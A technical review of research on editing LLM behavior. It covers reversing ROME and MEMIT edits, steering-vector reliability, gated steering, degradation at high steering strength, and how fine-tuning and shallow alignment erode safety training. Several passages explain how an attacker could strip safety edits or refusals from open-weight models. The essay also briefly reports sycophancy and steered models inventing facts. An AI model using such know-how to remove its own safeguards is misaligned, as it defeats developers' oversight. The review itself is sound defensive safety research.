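Someone who finds a malicious edit in a downloaded model may not have the original weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove single ROME edits using only the edited model. The researchers split the edited matrix into components ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition) and deleted the strongest ones. ROME adds one such component to the matrix, and in GPT2-XL the strongest component of the edited matrix was almost parallel to the added one, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.98. In Llama-3 the corresponding figure was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components.

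| Model | Original answer restored, one component deleted | Original answer restored, best setting | Edited answer remains, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J-6B | 32% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 63% | 26% |

Removing an edit was easier than restoring the original answer. On Llama-3-8B, about 14% of cases ended with neither the edited answer nor the original one. This figure is based only on the next token, so it doesn't measure whether longer answers recovered.

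Deleting whole components also removes other edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 factual edits and tried to reverse 50 of them. Their method learns which individual entries of the strongest components to shrink. It trains the model to match the version with all those components deleted, but only on the facts selected for reversal. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on one of two datasets. It shows how often the next token matched the edited model's for the edits to keep, and the original model's for the edits to reverse.

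| Method | ROME, to keep | ROME, to reverse | MEMIT, to keep | MEMIT, to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 100% | 3% | 100% | 3% |
| Delete the strongest components | 4% | 79% | 4% | 57% |
| Edit the selected facts back | 86% | 61% | 47% | 38% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 87% | 73% | 49% | 47% |

With MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers, reversing half of the edits changed the model's answers on about half of the others. On the second dataset, editing the facts back preserved more of the other edits than the new method did (91% against 84% with ROME). Both studies reversed edits to facts, and neither tested refusal or sycophancy.

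### Whether safety edits should be easy to undo

Easy reversal is useful because safety edits can be mistakes, and the developer may notice only after release, as with GPT-4o's sycophantic update. For example, the refusal edit that Sun and colleagues made to Llama-2-7B-Chat blocked more jailbreaks but reduced accuracy, and a developer might later decide that the added protection wasn't worth the lost accuracy. Easy reversal also makes it less risky to deploy a fix quickly, before testing every behavior it might affect.

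An edit that its developer can easily undo may be just as easy for an attacker to undo. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove a safety steering vector by deleting the code that adds it. An operator may also lose the edit by accident when moving the model to software that doesn't support it. Sun and colleagues list as an advantage of weight edits that the edited model runs with the standard computation, which also means there is no added step for someone to remove. Methods for reversing malicious edits could also reverse protective ones, since the calculation Youssef and colleagues use doesn't depend on the edit's purpose.

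Whether an edit should be easy to undo depends largely on who can undo it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can keep the original weights and restrict who may switch the edit off. Easy reversal then gives users no new way to remove the edit, and being able to correct mistakes seems more valuable than making the edit permanent. An insider or intruder with access to the switch could still turn the edit off, but the developer can reduce that risk by requiring approval for each change and logging it.

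A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the old one, so making an edit easy to reverse mostly helps people other than the developer. The argument for making safety edits hard to undo is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

Making an edit non-invertible does little to stop an attacker from restoring the original behavior. If the original weights are public, the attacker can download them instead of calculating them. Even if they aren't, the behavior can return while most of the edit remains in the weights. When Glass and colleagues suppressed refusals by editing models' weights and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data, this removed an average of 69% of the behavioral effect but reversed only about 0.4% of the weight edit. A developer who projects a direction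 out of an open-weight model should save what the projection removes, because losing it would make their own mistakes harder to correct.

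## Whether an edit holds under new inputs, stronger settings and further training

An edit can stop working, even if nobody tries to undo it, when users write prompts that the developer never tested, an operator turns up the edit's strength, or a customer fine-tunes the model for another purpose. An edit can work under one of these changes but fail under another, so a good result in one test is weak evidence about the rest.

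### When a steering vector pushes the wrong way

A steering vector can make a behavior more likely on average but less likely on many individual prompts, as *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reported. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's personality, political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviors. For each question, they checked whether a mean-difference vector at layer 13 raised the logit of the answer that showed the behavior relative to that of the other answer.

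The vector lowered the model's tendency toward the target behavior on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Some of these shifts were probably too small to change the model's answer, but at 50%, the average effect is almost useless to a developer for predicting what will happen on the next prompt.

The researchers also used seven kinds of training prompt to build separate vectors for each behavior. All seven kinds worked on average and none was clearly best, even though vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

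The wrong-way shifts make sense if a model represents one behavior differently on different prompts. Suppose the activations of examples with and without the behavior differ by (2, −1) on one kind of prompt and by (−0.5, 1) on another. Suppose also that adding a vector to the activations changes the behavior's score by the inner product of that vector and the difference for that kind of prompt. With equal numbers of each kind, the mean-difference vector is (0.75, 0). Adding it raises the score by 1.5 on the first kind and lowers it by 0.375 on the second. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behavior well.

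A developer can partly predict this from the training activations. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models and 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. They compared several statistics with how fast the logit difference rises as the vector's multiplier increases. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

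where $\mu$ is the mean-difference vector and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances of the activations with and without the behavior. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

This ratio depends on the coordinates. If $\mu = (2, 0)$ and every entry has variance 1 in both groups, the ratio is 1. Tripling the second entry everywhere and adjusting the next layer to compensate lowers the ratio to 0.2, but adding $\mu$ has the same effect on the model as before. The ratio still has some predictive power, which is modest evidence that Euclidean length in the trained coordinates carries useful information. Bhattarai and Alhanai do not include the natural comparison, an invariant ratio such as $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, among the four statistics they compare.

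### New languages

An edit can keep its intended effect on new inputs while doing more damage to other behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods for making Gemma models express a given concept. The researchers chose one strength per method using English prompts, then tested the methods at those strengths in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. A language model scored replies from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the unedited model in the same language.

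| Method | Site | Gain in target concept, English | Gain, new languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | Weights | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Trained vectors, strength set per token | Activations | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of mean activations | Activations | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
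| FLAS, a trained network that generates edits | Activations | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The mean-difference vector had the same effect on its target in English and in the new languages, but the model's replies strayed from the question more than twice as much in the new languages. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to include, 11 lost more relevance in the new languages and nine lost more fluency. A developer who checked only for the target concept would have missed most of these losses.

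LoRA and the trained per-token vectors both kept about 92% of their improvement in a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency, while the mean-difference vector kept 46% and FLAS kept 43%. The site didn't determine how well a method transferred. The concepts came from a general list of model features, so the results may not carry over to refusal or sycophancy.

### Applying an edit only when needed

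One way to limit damage on new inputs is to leave most of them alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to an existing steering method. For each token's activation $h$ and its steered version $T(h)$, the model continues with

$$(1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h),$$

where $g(h)$ is a probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the activation comes from text with the unwanted behavior. The gate avoids the type mismatch that affects adding a probe to an activation, because it uses the probe only as a function.

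The researchers trained the gate and the edit for toxicity on 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones and 32 neutral controls, then tested them on prompts from a different dataset. The table shows the percentage of toxic output at the strongest setting that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The last column shows the result of the best of three earlier conditional methods for each model.

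| Model | Unedited | Mean-difference vector | Same vector with the gate | Best earlier conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 |

The gate allows a stronger edit within the same limits on side effects, but it requires both the probe and the vector to work on new inputs. If the probe doesn't recognize a new form of toxicity, the edit has almost no effect on that toxicity, however good the vector is.

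Dalili and colleagues set their gate at the last token of the prompt and keep that value for the whole reply. If an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful reply, their gate may stay nearly closed, whereas a gate recomputed at every token can open partway through the reply.

### What goes wrong at high strength

Multiple-choice tests can't show how strong steering affects ordinary text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarized conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Mean-difference vectors controlled topic, sentiment and reading level well, but the quality of the summaries fell substantially at strengths above 2.

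Summary quality fell in two stages as steering strength increased. The models first invented facts that suited the edit. For example, when the vector favored positive sentiment, they added good news that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the steering direction. The first stage is more dangerous in practice because the summary still reads well. Larger models tolerated stronger steering than smaller ones.

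By contrast, steering for toxicity, the most safety-relevant property they tested, usually produced toxic text only at strengths of about 2 or more, where many summaries had degenerated into repeated toxic words. The researchers attribute this to the models' safety training. They also tried skipping the edit whenever an activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but weakened control.

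Steering can produce the target behavior more often even as more of the outputs become degenerate. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports both rates, and the table compares them for two vectors built from different sets of 128 training examples.

| Strength | First vector: success | First vector: degenerate | Second vector: success | Second vector: degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 51% | 10% | 53% | 0% |
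| 8 | 81% | 34% | 85% | 2% |
| 10 | 83% | 83% | 91% | 29% |
| 12 | 63% | 99% | 74% | 77% |

At strength 12, at least 62% of the first vector's replies counted as both successful and degenerate. At strength 8, the vectors had almost the same success rate but very different rates of degenerate output. The training examples therefore affected how strongly a vector could be applied without degrading the output, although a difference in the vectors' lengths could explain some of the gap.

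Output can also get worse in ways that can't be seen in a single reply. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) found that stronger steering made replies less diverse across four steering methods. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with the effect on the target. On both of their models, no activation method beat a well-written instruction on the target without also causing more side effects. Some weak edits improved unrelated scores, but reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and weren't a general benefit of small perturbations.

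### Why the best direction changes along the way

The Fisher metric describes the model at its current activation. As an edit moves the activation, the token probabilities change, which changes the metric. This is why, in the three-token example, ten short natural-gradient steps, with the metric recomputed for each step, disturbed "friend" much less than one large step did. At an intermediate layer, the Jacobian also changes, because the remaining layers are nonlinear.

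*Activation Flow* (2026) describes two ways to follow such a path. It first chooses a path $\gamma(t)$ for the logits, then finds activation shifts $x_n$ that produce it. The simpler scheme is

$$x_n = x_{n-1} + R(J_{n-1})\,\big(\gamma(t_n) - \gamma(t_{n-1})\big),$$

where $R(J)$ converts a desired change in logits into a change in the activation, using the Jacobian at the current point. Errors accumulate, because each step assumes that the previous one landed on the path. The corrected scheme replaces $\gamma(t_{n-1})$ with the logits actually reached, so each step also makes up for earlier errors.

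Suppose a shift of $x$ changes a logit by $\ln(1+x)$ and the target is a change of 1. One step based on the starting slope gives 0.69. Two steps with the slope recomputed give 0.81, or 0.87 if the second step also corrects for the first step's shortfall.

Recomputing an estimate during an edit is worthwhile only if the new estimate is accurate. On the 8B models, *FishBack* updates the softmax covariance and the probe's gradient at every step but keeps the Jacobian from the starting point. Recomputing the Jacobian took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results, because the estimation errors outweighed the benefit of using a current Jacobian.

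As steps get longer, the estimate of an edit's size can become inaccurate much sooner than its direction. In simulations with a small softmax model, *FishBack* took steps 82 to 1,183 times longer than the limit within which its second-order estimate of KL is guaranteed to be accurate. The direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact optimum. These steps were meant to change the concept only slightly, so the result doesn't show that one direction is enough for a strong edit.

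The second-order estimate of the divergence can be seriously wrong in size for rare behaviors. For a model with two possible outputs, the table compares the actual divergences with the estimate at the starting point, which is $\frac12 p(1-p)\delta^2$ when the logit difference changes by $\delta$.

| Probability of the behavior | Second-order estimate (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
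|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 10% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 50% → 1% | 2.64 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% → 50% | 0.024 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

The second-order estimate is the same for forward and reverse KL, so it can't distinguish them. In the last row, it is also too small by a factor of 29 for forward KL and 116 for reverse KL. An edit direction that makes a rare dangerous output common can seem to change the model very little when measured at the starting point, and a developer would notice this only by measuring again at the strength they intend to use.

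### Safety training under ordinary fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune safety-trained models for unrelated purposes, which can undo part of the safety training. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), training on medical instructions made all four models tested more likely to answer harmful questions.

The study then added unlearning to the medical training. The standard method lowered the probability of 40,000 listed harmful examples. Exclusive unlearning instead has the model generate its own text and pushes its next-token distributions on that text toward uniform, while ordinary training preserves its medical ability. This amounts to minimizing KL(model || uniform) on nearly everything outside the chosen domain. When a prompt produces a nearly uniform distribution, the system returns a fixed refusal.

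The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer. The last three columns use jailbreak prompts that were absent from training.

| Model | Harmful questions, original | Harmful questions, medical training | Jailbreaks, medical training | Jailbreaks, listed examples unlearned | Jailbreaks, exclusive unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8 | 19.4 | 48.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
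| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.6 | 18.9 | 60.3 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.9 | 18.9 | 39.2 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.9 | 13.4 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.3 |

Unlearning listed examples reduced harmful answers to direct questions to zero but left many jailbreaks working. Exclusive unlearning blocked nearly all of them but also removed harmless abilities, so it suits a medical assistant better than a general one. These results cover new inputs, but because the unlearning and the medical training happened together, they don't show whether the protection would survive another round of fine-tuning.

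### Safety that is only a few tokens deep

Safety training can be easy to lose partly because of where in a reply it acts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful replies, one token at a time. Their next-token distributions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so the training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal.

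A total KL for the whole reply can't reveal this. Forward KL is a sum over tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid y_{<k}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid y_{<k})\big)\big],$$

and very different profiles can have the same sum. Suppose the original model always completes a harmful 20-token reply. One edit makes it refuse 98.5% of the time at the first token and changes nothing else. Another gives it a 19% chance of breaking off with a refusal at each of the 20 tokens.

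| | Refusal only at the start | Refusal possible throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL at the first token (nats) | 4.2 | 0.21 |
| Forward KL at each later token (nats) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Total (nats) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Harmful replies completed | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Completed if later training erases the change at the first five tokens | 100% | 4.3% |

The edits are equally large and effective until something changes the opening of a reply. To detect the difference, a developer has to compute the profile along harmful replies, because replies sampled from the edited model would nearly all be refusals and would show little about what the model does once a harmful reply has started.

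Qi and colleagues also found that limiting how much later fine-tuning could change the first few tokens preserved more of the safety training, though the edit itself remained shallow.

### Matching outputs, altering representations and filtering data

Unlearning faces a similar problem, since a model can stop showing a capability without losing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested an idealized case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) by training a model to imitate the outputs of another model that had never seen the unwanted material. The imitator behaved like a model without the capability, but with a little fine-tuning it regained the capability much faster than a model learning it from scratch.

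A randomly initialized student trained on the outputs of an unlearned model copied its behavior without acquiring the hidden capability, and learned that capability much more slowly under further training. A version that uses less compute starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise made the unlearning more durable but required more training to repair the model. Matching outputs can therefore produce a fragile or a durable result, depending on the starting weights.

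Filtering harmful material out of the training data gives the most durable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing safeguards added after training, including methods that alter a model's internal representations of harmful text.

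Filtering held up under further training but failed on one kind of new input, because the models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. It also requires training a new model, so a developer can't use it to edit an existing one. Filtering removes knowledge, whereas sycophancy and refusal are tendencies that appear in text on every subject, so it is much less clear what a developer would filter out to change them.

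### Is a smaller edit more fragile?

These results might suggest that keeping an edit small makes it easy to lose. The argument would go roughly as follows:

1. A small edit leaves the model close to where it started.
2. Returning over a short distance takes only a small change.
3. Further training readily makes small changes.
4. Therefore further training easily removes small edits.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how size is measured. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the imitators and students had similar outputs but very different durability, so distance between outputs can't explain the difference. Their noise experiments fit the argument better if size means distance in weights, since adding more noise moved the model further from its original weights and made the unlearning last longer.

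But distance in weights doesn't protect a model either. In the one-unit ReLU network, changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0.5 leaves every output the same. A small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which rises from 2 to 4.25, so training can now change the model's behavior about twice as fast. Noise probably helps because, unlike rescaling, it destroys structure that the hidden capability needs.

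The second premise is true of Euclidean length but not of forward KL. Under forward KL, undoing an edit can be a much larger or smaller change than making it.

The third premise leaves out the direction in which training moves the weights. As a simple model, suppose the original weights already fit the fine-tuning data. Training then shrinks each component of an edit at a rate set by the curvature of the loss in that direction. The table shows how two edits change over one unit of training time.

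| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.2 |
| Curvature on the fine-tuning data | 2 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL on the fine-tuning data (nats) | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Share of the edit left after training | 14% | 99% |

Edit B is smaller under both measures and lasts far longer. It barely affects predictions on the fine-tuning data, so training does little to remove it. An edit that stays local on ordinary prompts could therefore last longer under ordinary fine-tuning, contrary to the argument. This would not protect it from training on the edited behavior itself.

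Edits hold up less well under real fine-tuning than in this model. Training on medical instructions rewards answering, and the models in Sasaki and colleagues' study also became more willing to answer harmful questions. When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned models that had been edited to suppress refusals, most of the edit's effect disappeared although almost all of the weight change remained. Training evidently restored the original behavior through other weight changes rather than by reversing the edit.

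Calling an edit "fragile" also requires saying what makes it fail. Under stronger settings, the edits that break down are usually the larger ones, as in the summarization experiments. On new inputs, the result depends on what made the edit small. Covariance weighting, for instance, makes a factual edit disturb other keys less but can also weaken it on rephrased questions.

### Tests that vary only the geometry

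An experiment that tests whether the geometry affects robustness has to hold the site and behavior fixed and change only the measure or coordinates. For stronger settings, *FishBack* comes close to this by comparing Euclidean and pullback steps at four levels of the target concept, but it covers only verb forms and the next token.

The comparison of COAST with Slerp is safety-relevant and covers a range of strengths, but it found almost no difference between the two. Yang and colleagues included a norm-preserving rotation among their 23 methods, but they left it out of their main results for new languages because its improvement in English, like that of some other methods, was too small.

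No published experiment appears to vary only the geometry of an edit and then fine-tune the edited model. One could match a Euclidean edit and a pullback edit to the same layer for their effect on refusals, then build each into the biases of a separate copy of the model so that later training can change it. Fine-tuning both copies on the same ordinary data would show which edit keeps more of its effect.
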